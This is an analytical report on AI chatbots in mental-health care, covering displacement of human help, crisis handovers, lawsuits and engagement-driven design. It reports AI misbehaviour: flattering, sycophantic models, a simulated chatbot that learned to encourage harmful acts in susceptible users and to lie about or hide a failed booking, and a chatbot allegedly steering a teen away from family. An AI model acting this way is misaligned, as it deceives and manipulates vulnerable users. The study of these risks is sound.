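If 42 of every 100 users follow up with human care, the chatbot could have drawn as many as 58 away from it or led as many as 42 to it. No survey of what users did afterwards can narrow this range, however large the sample, because the effect depends on what they would have done without the chatbot.

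The middle column also shows why a net change of zero isn't necessarily harmless. Ten people lost professional help and ten others gained it. If the ten who lost it were suicidal and the ten who gained it had trouble with exams, the chatbot did serious damage even though the total stayed the same. The table also doesn't account for delay, so a person who talks to a chatbot for eight months before seeing a psychiatrist counts as a success.

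There is some evidence for each account. A survey of Saudi women, *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, found that those who used AI more were less inclined to seek professional help, as substitution would predict. But the survey recruited far fewer women than planned, and the paper acknowledges that some women may have turned to AI because they were already reluctant to see a professional. For the second account, KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental-health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. It also found that 7% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care, which could be a first step towards getting it. Students quoted in *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* thought AI could help some people "build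 up the courage to talk to someone".

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the RAND survey, reports more chatbot use among young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health. The odds ratio was 1.89, equivalent to the difference between a rate of 17% and one of about 28%. The medical news outlet AJMC (2026) interprets this as a sign that chatbots can work alongside formal care. According to Health Tech World's *One in five young people rely on chatbots for health advice*, the researchers suspect that many young people use chatbots as substitutes because professionals are scarce. Both explanations may hold, for different teenagers. Or distressed people may simply try everything, in which case we can learn little from the correlation about how one kind of help affects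 the other.

### Trials of what people do next

Researchers have mostly studied the conversation itself. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) notes that comparatively little research has examined whether repeated use strengthens, redirects or displaces a user's other relationships. A few studies come close to addressing this, and those on professional help suggest a different effect from those on friends and family.

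The best evidence on professional help comes from a six-month trial of an AI mental-health app in Mexico, reported in Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*. The trial included 1,964 women with mild to severe psychological distress. Women who received access to the app were more likely to seek traditional psychotherapy than those who did not. Their mental health also improved by 0.3 standard deviations, and the extra therapy doesn't explain most of that improvement. Because access was assigned at random, the trial is evidence that a cheap digital alternative doesn't necessarily draw people away from therapists.

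The study is weaker evidence about ChatGPT. *Evaluating the Impacts of a Well-Being Mobile App in Mexico*, apparently a registration of the same project, describes an app with an emotional diary, structured courses and a chatbot trained on material from cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard talking treatment. Women who had worked through a course on anxiety may have come to see therapy as worth trying. A general-purpose chatbot offers such a course only if someone asks. The women also had low to medium incomes (Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez, 2025, *Digital Mental Health Care*). If few of them would have seen a therapist without the app, it had little therapy to replace.

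In the trials concerning friends and family, people's stated preferences changed. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Participants rated AI's support as better only if they had chosen AI. Yet talking to AI made people more willing to choose it in future, even if they had wanted a person. Someone who opens a chatbot at 2 a.m. only because their friends are asleep may therefore become more willing to use it when their friends are awake.

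The human partner in these experiments was a stranger typing messages, though, and a chatbot can compete more easily with a stranger than with a sister. Shi and colleagues also analysed a month of daily conversations, apparently from the trial by Fang and colleagues. Preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Shi and colleagues conclude that choices of emotional support are "progressively redirecting away from human connection". They measured whom people said they would prefer to talk to, and did not check whom those people then talked to.

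One trial did measure time spent with other people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 Americans discuss personal dilemmas over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Most people are more inclined to take such problems to friends and family than to AI. That gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among people who used the flattering chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The flattering chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), but they spent as much time with others.

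A separate experiment in the same paper suggests how a chatbot might displace conversations with friends and family. After one chat with the flattering model, people felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough. They also expected that it would take more effort to make a friend or relative understand. Someone could therefore see their friends as often as ever but stop talking to them about a divorce. Both results compare one chatbot with another, so they show the effect of flattery rather than the effect of having a free chatbot at all.

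*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed companion users over time. Those who used companions more intensively reported less in-person contact, and people with less contact later reported lower well-being. The estimated effect of heavier use on well-being through reduced contact was tiny (−0.02). The study also didn't assign anyone to use a companion more, so the pattern could have arisen because people whose social lives were already shrinking used companions more.

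None of these trials compared visits to professionals between people given a general-purpose chatbot and people denied one. Such a comparison is difficult because anyone denied a chatbot can easily open a free one. A clinic could instead invite a random half of the people waiting for therapy to use a chatbot in the meantime, then record who attends the first appointment. A provider could also randomly vary message limits or night-time hours among new users who had agreed to it, including people who have never had therapy, while keeping emergency information open to everyone. Both studies should take visits from clinical records, because people's memories of whether they sought "less" or "more" help are vague, and ask people every few days whom they had confided in. A study would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect a fall from 42% to 37% in the share who see a professional, and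 more if many in the comparison group used a competitor's chatbot. A year would be long enough to tell whether people were delaying professional help or replacing it.

### In through the gaps, held by design?

*Engagement-Optimized Care* argues that people turn to chatbots when therapy is too expensive or friends are unavailable. Many start with work or homework and drift into personal matters without noticing. The retention features discussed in earlier sections, such as human-like cues, constant agreement and open-ended replies, then keep them talking. Users know the risks and continue because they have nothing better.

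The gaps are real, but they explain too little of AI use to support the argument. In the sample of Ueda and colleagues, 43% of people currently seeing a professional used AI for their mental health every week, compared with 24% of people who had never seen one. People with no close friend to confide in and people on low incomes were no more likely to use it than others. The argument fits KFF's uninsured respondents much better, although they were also younger, and young people use AI more regardless of insurance. It might also fit past clients if they stopped seeing a therapist because they could no longer afford one, but the survey doesn't report why they stopped.

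*Engagement-Optimized Care* counts the hours when a therapist is unavailable as gaps in care, along with problems too small to bring to a friend, so even someone who sees a therapist for an hour a week has a gap of 167 hours. This fairly describes why people like chatbots, but it also means almost everyone has a gap in care, so the claim that people come to chatbots through one can hardly be wrong. It would be more informative to distinguish users who can't afford human help from those filling the time between appointments, because a cheaper clinic would help only the first group.

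Some evidence supports the idea of drift. In the Australian survey, 35.6% of people who discussed their mental health with AI used it at least daily for any purpose, compared with 10.7% of everyone else. Among the Belgian students, 28.8% said they used chatbots for mental health because they used them for everything. This suggests that people turn to chatbots out of habit at least as much as need.

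Most users do not turn to chatbots for mental health support very often. In Ueda and colleagues' sample, two-thirds of weekly users turned to AI for their mental health on only one or two days a week, and 8% did so daily. Among the Belgian students, 68.5% did so rarely and none did so every day. *Engagement-Optimized Care* recruited only people who already used a chatbot for emotional support at least once a week, which excluded anyone who had tried one and lost interest. Its account of why people keep using chatbots therefore describes a minority, although an important one if it includes the heavy users who have stopped seeing counsellors.

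Even for them, the effects of design are hard to separate from those of availability. The study lists "persistent responsiveness" among the features that deepen reliance, but a chatbot that always responds also fills the gap when human help is missing. One person quoted in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* was still waiting for therapy and kept planning to take a break from AI, but felt unable to cope without it when upsetting memories returned. This person might have relied just as much on a blunter chatbot that didn't end its replies with questions, because the wait for therapy was what kept them using AI. The trials of warmth and flattery show that a chatbot's manner adds to attachment, but they don't show how much people would keep using chatbots without it.

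*Engagement-Optimized Care* reports that for most participants the chatbot "did not replace existing sources of support". Its discussion is less cautious, warning that a chatbot can gradually displace therapy and friendships. It bases this warning on other research, including the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, but in that trial time with other people did not fall.

The last step, that people stay because they lack alternatives, is only partly right. Kikuchi and colleagues found that Americans under 30 are among the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, and that 49% of them think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness. Young people seem to use chatbots despite misgivings, though the sceptics and the users may be different people. The Australian survey offers more direct evidence, because people who had tried both AI and a therapist said which they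 would choose in an ideal world. If they had used AI only because they could not get a therapist, most should have chosen the therapist alone, but 59 of the 82 still wanted AI, including 43 who wanted a professional as well.

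## Do the products pass people on to human help?

The Australian survey suggests that many people want both a chatbot and a therapist. How well the two work together depends partly on the handover, when a product passes a user on to a human service or a trusted person.

When a user tells a chatbot that they don't see the point of going on, the company has already decided what counts as a warning sign. Its software might look for certain words, have a second model read the conversation, add up a questionnaire score or wait for the user to press a button. If the threshold is low, people who are grieving or writing a crime novel get crisis messages they don't need, but if it is high, the software misses people who only hint at their distress.

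The company has also decided what kind of help the user gets. A phone number is very easy to provide, but the user has to make the call and tell the whole story again. A live transfer to a counsellor, with a summary of the chat, is much easier for the user but requires a counsellor to be on duty, even at 2 a.m. A message to a friend or parent takes the user no effort at the time but gives them less control over who knows. If the chat continues after the user is given a number, they have less reason to call it, but ending the chat may leave them alone without calling anyone.

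### A chatbot at the clinic's front door

Users have to do very little to get a referral through Limbic Access, a chatbot from the British company Limbic. It opens automatically when someone visits the website of an NHS Talking Therapies service, which provides free psychological treatment for anxiety and depression in England. The chatbot asks for contact details, checks eligibility and goes through standard symptom questionnaires. It then attaches the answers to the referral record, according to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* reports that if a patient expresses suicidal intent, the chatbot directs them to emergency services and sends the clinic a "crisis alert".

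In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (2023), Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, a team from Limbic itself, studied whether the chatbot brought in more patients. They compared 14 services that had adopted it with 14 similar ones where patients could refer themselves through a web form, counting referrals in the three months before and after each launch. The data covered about 129,400 patients. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2024, and The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* reviews the results.

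| Change in referrals | Services with the chatbot | Comparison services |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | +15% | +6% |
| Asian and Asian British patients | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British patients | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary patients | +179% | −5% |

The published 15% increase in referrals is probably too low. Referrals to the services with the chatbot rose 17.5%, from 30,690 to 36,070. The published figure seems to come from dividing the increase by the later total. If referrals had grown only as fast as in the comparison group, these services would have received about 3,500 fewer over the three months, or roughly 250 fewer per service.

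The rise among non-binary patients looks very large partly because there were few of them before the launch. In the 2023 version, the rise was 235%, and its margin of error implies that there were only about 100 non-binary patients across all 14 services before the launch. Some of the increase may also have come from better records, if the chatbot offered a suitable answer to the gender question and the older forms did not. The results for Asian and Black patients are based on larger numbers.

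It is less clear why a chatbot should do better than a web form. Habicht and colleagues sorted 42,332 comments from people who had used the chatbot and found that most praise was for convenience. Gender-minority and bisexual patients were more likely than others to mention the absence of a human, but the web form had no human in it either, as Sin (2024) points out in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*. Sin suggests that the chatbot's encouraging manner kept people answering a long list of questions they might otherwise have abandoned. The comments aren't enough to test this explanation, because they averaged only 51 characters and came from people who had finished.

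Placement may explain some of the effect. A chatbot that opens by itself is harder to overlook than a form elsewhere on the site, so a form that opened by itself might have brought in more patients too. The team ran a separate randomised experiment in which people rated the chatbot as better to use than a standard form or a chatbot without AI, but those people were only imagining that they needed therapy. The services in the main study also chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and the ones that did may have been trying harder to attract patients in other ways.

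Even so, this is fairly good evidence that a chatbot can lead people towards human care when a company builds it for that purpose. The people it worked on had already reached a clinic's website, so they were presumably close to asking for help. Someone who opens ChatGPT to complain about their boss may be much further from doing so.

In the 2023 version, Habicht and colleagues estimated that about 14,000 additional patients had "found their way into treatment" thanks to the chatbot, but they had counted referrals, and a referred patient may not go on to be treated. Sin warns that extra referrals may only move the bottleneck further along. The study found no significant effect on waiting times or access to assessments, which is encouraging, but it covered only three months, and a queue may take longer to build up.

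### An app for the waiting list

Wysa has been tested after referral, with patients waiting for therapy. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, randomly assigned London patients to receive the app or to wait without it for 12 weeks. Both groups continued to receive normal care. The trial ran in 2022 and 2023 and used a version of Wysa that relied on prepared content.

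The team wanted 480 patients but recruited 76, of whom 46 completed the trial. Depression scores fell by 2.6 points on a 27-point scale in both groups. Adjusted for patients' starting scores, the difference between the groups was 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 points in Wysa's favour to 3.4 points against it. Meinert and colleagues considered a difference of two points clinically meaningful, so the results are compatible with the app helping, having no effect or doing harm.

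Use of the app was low. Twelve of the 30 patients in the final Wysa group never used it, and those who dropped out of the trial may have used it even less. The four patients the team interviewed were glad to have some support while they waited but found the chatbot repetitive. Wysa was free and always available, and the NHS recommended it to these patients, yet many ignored it, so price and availability may not fully explain why people turn to chatbots. ChatGPT's ability to hold a conversation about almost anything must account for some of its appeal.

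During the trial, patients who had Wysa attended an average of 5.7 NHS therapy sessions, compared with 5.9 for those who didn't. There was no obvious sign that the app replaced therapy, but 46 people are far too few to rule it out.

The trial also shows how Wysa hands users over to help. Users can ask for escalation, and the software scans their messages for signs of risk. Staff review both kinds of alert. Four users asked for escalation during the trial, and the software flagged suicidal language from one. All of them received directions to appropriate help. The team had excluded people with suicidal thoughts at the start, so screening evidently doesn't remove the need for a handover later.

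### What ChatGPT does in a crisis

ChatGPT has no clinical service of its own, so it has to refer people elsewhere. In sensitive conversations it may encourage users to contact a professional, a helpline, the emergency services or someone they trust, and it can display local crisis numbers. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would start moving some conversations showing acute distress to its slower reasoning models, whichever model the user had picked. This may produce a better reply, but it doesn't connect the user to a human.

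In May 2026, OpenAI launched a ChatGPT feature that does involve other people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify this contact, encourages the user to reach out to them first, and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes none of the conversation.

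Parents can receive similar alerts if they link their account to a teenager's. The table compares these handovers with those of Limbic and Wysa.

| Handover | What sets it off | Who learns of it | What is left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbic referral | Completing the chat on a clinic's website | The clinic, with the answers attached | Attending the assessment |
| Limbic crisis alert | Reporting suicidal intent | The clinic | Contacting emergency services |
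| Wysa escalation, in the London trial | A user's request, or risky language | A human reviewer | Following the directions to help |
| ChatGPT helpline message | Signs of distress, or a request about self-harm | Nobody | Ringing or texting, and explaining everything |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | Apparent serious danger, confirmed by reviewers | One adult chosen beforehand | Setting it up in advance |
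| ChatGPT parental alert | Signs of acute distress on a linked account | A parent or guardian | Nothing, once the accounts are linked |

Trusted Contact is off unless the user sets it up. Judging by the research on defaults, most people will probably never do so, including many who would agree if asked. OpenAI can't switch the feature on for everyone because it doesn't know whom to contact, but it could ask every new adult user whether they want it and accept "no" as an answer. In the organ donation experiment, asking people directly worked nearly as well as an opt-out default.

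Even if every user signed up, there would still be gaps. People with nobody to name as a contact are among those who most need to be connected with human help. OpenAI aims to complete its reviews in under an hour, which is quick for a human check but slow in an emergency. If someone turns to the chatbot at 2 a.m. because a friend is asleep, the alert may go to that same friend. Some users may also say less once they know about the alerts. Those who confide in AI because they fear how a professional would react could move to a chatbot without alerts.

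OpenAI calls these situations rare, but its announcement gives no figures for how many people have named a contact, how many alerts have gone out or how many dangerous conversations the monitoring misses. Independent researchers could stage conversations and name colleagues as contacts, but every convincing fake would take up reviewers' time that a real user might need. A fair test therefore requires OpenAI's cooperation. It should measure false alarms as well as missed cases, and track whether the contact got in touch with the user and what happened next.

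At least one outside study has tested companion apps, though it is now old. De Freitas and colleagues sent several apps messages like those a person in crisis might write, and reported in *Chatbots and mental health* (2023) that the apps often failed to recognise distress or respond to it appropriately. In October 2024, Character.AI added a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line when they mention suicide or self-harm. Such a pop-up comes from the company, while the character stays in role. The software also has to distinguish despairing messages about the user from those that are part of a story, which is harder on an app built for role-play than on a clinic's website.

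### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known dispute over a chatbot's alleged failure to direct a user to human help is the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide that April. His parents allege that over several months ChatGPT became his closest confidant, suggested that it understood him better than his family did, and discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt. These allegations have yet to be tested at trial.

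OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer, filed in November 2025, the company argued that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used the chatbot, that he evaded its safeguards in breach of the company's terms, and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

The two accounts of what ChatGPT wrote don't necessarily conflict. A chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and make the user's family seem less able to help in another. If both happened, the number of crisis messages would be weak evidence of which way the whole conversation steered him. If ChatGPT did recommend help 100 times, that suggests the safeguard kept working, but it also means the same advice failed repeatedly while the conversation continued.

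In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including this one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. By 1 December, there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so it falls outside the stricter law on defective products. The families say its design put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

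The newest of these suits concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts. Trusted Contact, which launched about two weeks after his death, would not have covered him because it is only for adults. A parental alert would have required linked accounts. Parents who see no danger have little reason to link accounts, and his father said the family had never worried about his use of ChatGPT.

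### Chatbots that play the therapist

Some chatbots present themselves as the help a user might otherwise seek. Users of Character.AI can create their own characters, and the BBC reported in January 2024 that one called "Psychologist" had received 78 million messages.

The label on a chatbot could affect whether users seek human help, even if the replies were identical. Someone who regards a chatbot as a stopgap has a reason to keep looking for a therapist, while someone who feels they already have one may stop. Human therapists are expected to refer clients they can't adequately help. A character called "Psychologist" may have no one to refer users to, even though its name suggests the profession's authority.

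The evidence for this effect is indirect. The flattering model tested by Ibrahim and colleagues made people more likely to feel they had talked enough, even though it didn't claim to be a therapist. The patients interviewed in the Wysa trial trusted the app partly because it came from the NHS, so credentials seem to affect how people receive a chatbot. Lee, Wright and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 Americans with anxiety for *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*. Most wanted some human involvement in AI therapy and worried that people would see chatbots as a replacement for therapists. But they were describing a general risk, and people who want human involvement may not seek it.

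A therapist character might have the opposite effect on some people. Someone frightened of a first appointment could rehearse it with the character and find the real one less daunting. Researchers could compare the two effects by giving the same model different labels, such as "therapist", "self-help tool" and "help while you wait", and recording how many people in each group booked an appointment over the following months.

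### Filling the white space

In *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Kabrel, Stade and colleagues propose a different role for chatbots. They argue that companies have concentrated on imitating the therapy session, which takes up very little of a patient's time. In their example of a year, a patient spends three months waiting, three months in weekly therapy and six months in aftercare. Even during the three months of therapy, the session takes up one of about 112 waking hours a week.

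Kabrel and colleagues would use AI in the "white space" outside therapy sessions, when often no human is available. This includes prevention and screening, time on waiting lists, and the periods between sessions and after treatment. A chatbot might explain to a waiting patient what therapy involves, help with homework between sessions, or check for signs of relapse six months after treatment. A clinician or care coordinator would remain responsible for the patient, and AI would make no important clinical decision alone. If it detected acute risk, it would provide crisis information and alert a named clinical contact.

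This arrangement would remove the main weakness of a helpline message, because the person responding would already know the patient. But it also needs people to read the alerts, and Kabrel and colleagues admit that coordinators are often overstretched and could replace therapists as the bottleneck. They also recognize that patients won't use an approved chatbot that is noticeably harder to use than ChatGPT. The Wysa trial, in which 40% of the patients never used the app, suggests that this is a serious problem.

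Kabrel and colleagues are too confident when they write that a health system with integrated AI would "demonstrably" be better than one without. Limbic's results support this claim for referral, but the Wysa trial found no benefit for patients on a waiting list and was too small to rule one out. Kabrel and colleagues also call for controlled trials of prevention and aftercare, which suggests that the question is still open.

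The proposal is also weakest for people who have no clinic. With no coordinator to alert, the chatbot falls back on telling the user to seek professional help. Someone who has been on a waiting list for eight months, or who has rung a helpline and found it useless, may feel rejected when they tell the chatbot something painful and hear this advice for the fifth time. They might reasonably decide to stop mentioning the problem, and the safeguard would then have made them harder to help.

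The design by Kabrel and colleagues partly avoids this difficulty because the chatbot keeps supporting the patient while a human takes responsibility. A general-purpose chatbot could do some of this. After giving a phone number once, it could ask whether the user has tried it and what went wrong, then help with something smaller, such as drafting a text to a sister or working out what to tell a doctor. It would still have to repeat the number if the danger increased. A patient in the study by Lee and colleagues complained that with customer service "you have to go through 400 chatbots" to get an answer. A chatbot that keeps someone company until they reach a human could also end up delaying them, particularly if its maker earns more the longer they stay.

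## How does the way a product earns money shape its design?

Whether a company earns more when people stay longer depends on what it charges for. If someone sends 50 extra messages in an evening, a company that shows advertisements in its app earns more, while one that charges a fixed monthly price only has higher costs.

### Five sources of income

| Source of income | What brings in more money | What pushes the other way |
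|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | People who keep renewing | Every message costs the provider money |
| Advertising | Time in the app, and knowing what users might buy | Users who leave because of the adverts |
| In-app purchases | Moments when a user badly wants something that costs extra | Users who feel cheated and leave |
| Usage fees | More messages and longer replies | Customers who notice the bill |
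| Contracts with employers or health services | Whatever the contract counts | A buyer who checks the results before renewing |

In-app purchases reward companies for designs that interrupt people when they most want to continue. The companion that quarrelled with its user until she had to buy more messages fits this pattern. Usage fees are most common where developers build products on another company's model and pay by the amount of text. These fees give the model's owner a reason to favour wordy replies, but developers watch their bills and can switch to a terser model.

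Under a contract, someone other than the user pays for the product. If an employer pays a fixed sum for each member of staff, the provider saves money when nobody opens the app, at least until the employer sees the usage figures and decides not to renew. A health service could pay for completed referrals, which would favour a product like Limbic's chatbot. It could also pay for each patient who recovers, which would reward providers for treating patients well, but also for recruiting patients who would have recovered anyway.

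Many chatbot companies also rely on investors' money. Investors may value user growth long before the users are profitable, so a company can have a reason to increase engagement even while it loses money on every conversation.

### What a flat fee rewards

A flat fee seems to remove the reason to prolong conversations. In any one month, the most profitable subscriber is one who pays and never logs in. But people who never log in eventually cancel. Roughly, the profit a provider can expect from a new subscriber is

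(monthly price − cost per message × messages per month) ÷ share of subscribers who cancel each month

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each message costs the provider one cent. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Design | Messages per month | Cancel each month | Expected profit per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 300 | 10% | $170 |
| A version people are reluctant to give up | 600 | 6% | $233 |
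| A version that only prolongs conversations | 600 | 10% | $140 |

The provider gains $63 when a new design makes people reluctant to cancel, even though its computing costs double. It loses $30 when a design only makes people talk more. This provider would therefore lose money on a closing question unless it also kept people subscribed, but would profit greatly from attachment. The sadness that people in the British warmth trial felt about losing their chatbot could be worth more to the provider than an extra half-hour of chat. Usefulness is also profitable, because people seldom cancel something they need.

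### How a metric reaches the model

A company can unintentionally build a chatbot that pushes users to keep using it. A team chooses something it can measure within days, such as the share of users who return. It then runs an A/B test, which randomly gives some users a new version and others the old one, and releases the version that scores better. Users rate its replies, and the company uses those ratings to train the next version.

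Suppose a company tests two versions for a week, with 10,000 people on each (the results are invented).

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Came back on an average day of the test | 40 in 100 | 44 in 100 |
| Said a month later that the chatbot had been worth their time | 70 in 100 | 60 in 100 |

With groups this large, chance can't plausibly explain a four-point gap, so the company ships version B on the eighth day. It never sees the second row because the test ends before anyone could answer the question. Version B might get this result by praising people's plans. Those users would come back the next day in a good mood and find out three weeks later that their plans were poor. The company would then build the next version from B and train it on ratings from people who are still pleased with B. The appeal of warm models faded in the British trial, which is another reason to expect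 a one-week test to favor the wrong version.

*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares A/B testing to model training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the developer keeps a change to the model only if it earns a reward. A company that ships only the versions that retain more users does the same thing on a larger scale. The comparison is fair, but a company tests only a few versions at a time, while training makes thousands of small adjustments. A/B testing probably pushes a model only weakly toward retaining users unless the company also trains it directly on engagement.

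*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company behind the companion app Chai trained a second model to predict signs of engagement, such as whether a user would send another message. The chatbot drafted several replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. In live tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. The researchers assumed that people who keep chatting are enjoying themselves. But angry participants in the farewell experiments also sent more messages, which suggests that this is not always true.

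*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), published by Meta, is a more recent and more elaborate example. It covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to increase the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement, which roughly mean how regularly people use the characters and how much they use them when they do. Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the team trained the model to favour the higher-ranked ones. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch improved on the one before, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

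Each of those tests lasted seven days. The team also tracked other features of the replies, such as false refusals, emoji and preachiness, but the paper reports no measure of whether users were glad a month later that they had spent the time. Version 12 also failed by the team's own measure, as depth of engagement fell by 2.9% even though the model that predicted people's preferences scored that version far above its predecessor. The team had trained so heavily on the predictions that they stopped matching what real users did.

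### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

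OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring an earlier version the next day. OpenAI now describes the launch as "the wrong call". In its first post on the episode, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces in part, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

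Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of the employees said that people who tried the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI's account lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure but doesn't mention daily returns, so the evidence that return visits helped HH win comes from these employees.

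Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the version the company had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the one before. A company that chooses between whole models can't easily keep such improvements without also keeping the flattery.

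Many of the people quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) believed that companies make chatbots sycophantic on purpose to keep users engaged. In OpenAI's account, the company's choices to use ratings and to trust its test results were enough to cause sycophancy without any such intent.

### Training on the most susceptible users

A company that looks only at averages can also miss harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation how this could happen. The researchers took a small Meta model with ordinary safety training and repeatedly trained it on ratings from users played by another model.

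In one setting, users discussed temptations such as drugs or theft with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most rated sensible advice highly, but 2% gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. In training, the chatbot learned to identify these users from their background notes and encourage the behaviour, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model.

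The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in one case it produced a subtler problem. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot trained on unfiltered ratings had learned to lie and say it had booked the trip. After training on filtered data, it mostly stopped lying and instead tried to talk people out of travelling, so that they wouldn't notice the failure.

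The study by Williams and colleagues shows that a few users who reward bad behaviour could be enough to teach it to a model, and that the company might see only rising satisfaction scores. It can't show how many real users would reward such behaviour, because the simulated users were designed to do so.

Later work with real data supports part of this. Nie and colleagues tried to predict which replies users would give a thumbs-up and concluded that the predictions were unsuitable for direct use as a training reward. One reason was that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained on those ratings would learn to flatter. They used the predictions only to help choose training examples.

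Another group at Meta found that human ratings explain less of chatbots' sycophancy than a simple account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of people's choices between chatbot replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest when the user was right, in which case agreeing isn't sycophantic.

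Who gives the ratings seems to matter a great deal. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, but annotators recruited from five countries to represent diverse values favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings from anyone who clicks may therefore get a more flattering one than a company that recruits its raters carefully. None of the study's three collections of ratings consisted of thumbs-up data from ordinary ChatGPT use, so the study doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation.

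Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from a change made after training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This step involved no rating or sales target, and a company might add such profiles simply to make its answers more relevant.

### What is known about internal targets

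Companies rarely publish their engagement targets. Meta's paper states a goal but no target figure. The most specific report about OpenAI is by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who write that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure by April 2025, and that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to four employees, he wrote that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

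OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but HH also brought people back and OpenAI withdrew it, so the company knows that return visits can rise for bad reasons. A team could reach a 5% goal by fixing bugs or adding a popular feature, so the goal isn't evidence of manipulation. It would be more informative to know whether OpenAI also used a measure, such as users' later regret, that could lead it to reject a version even if the version met the goal.

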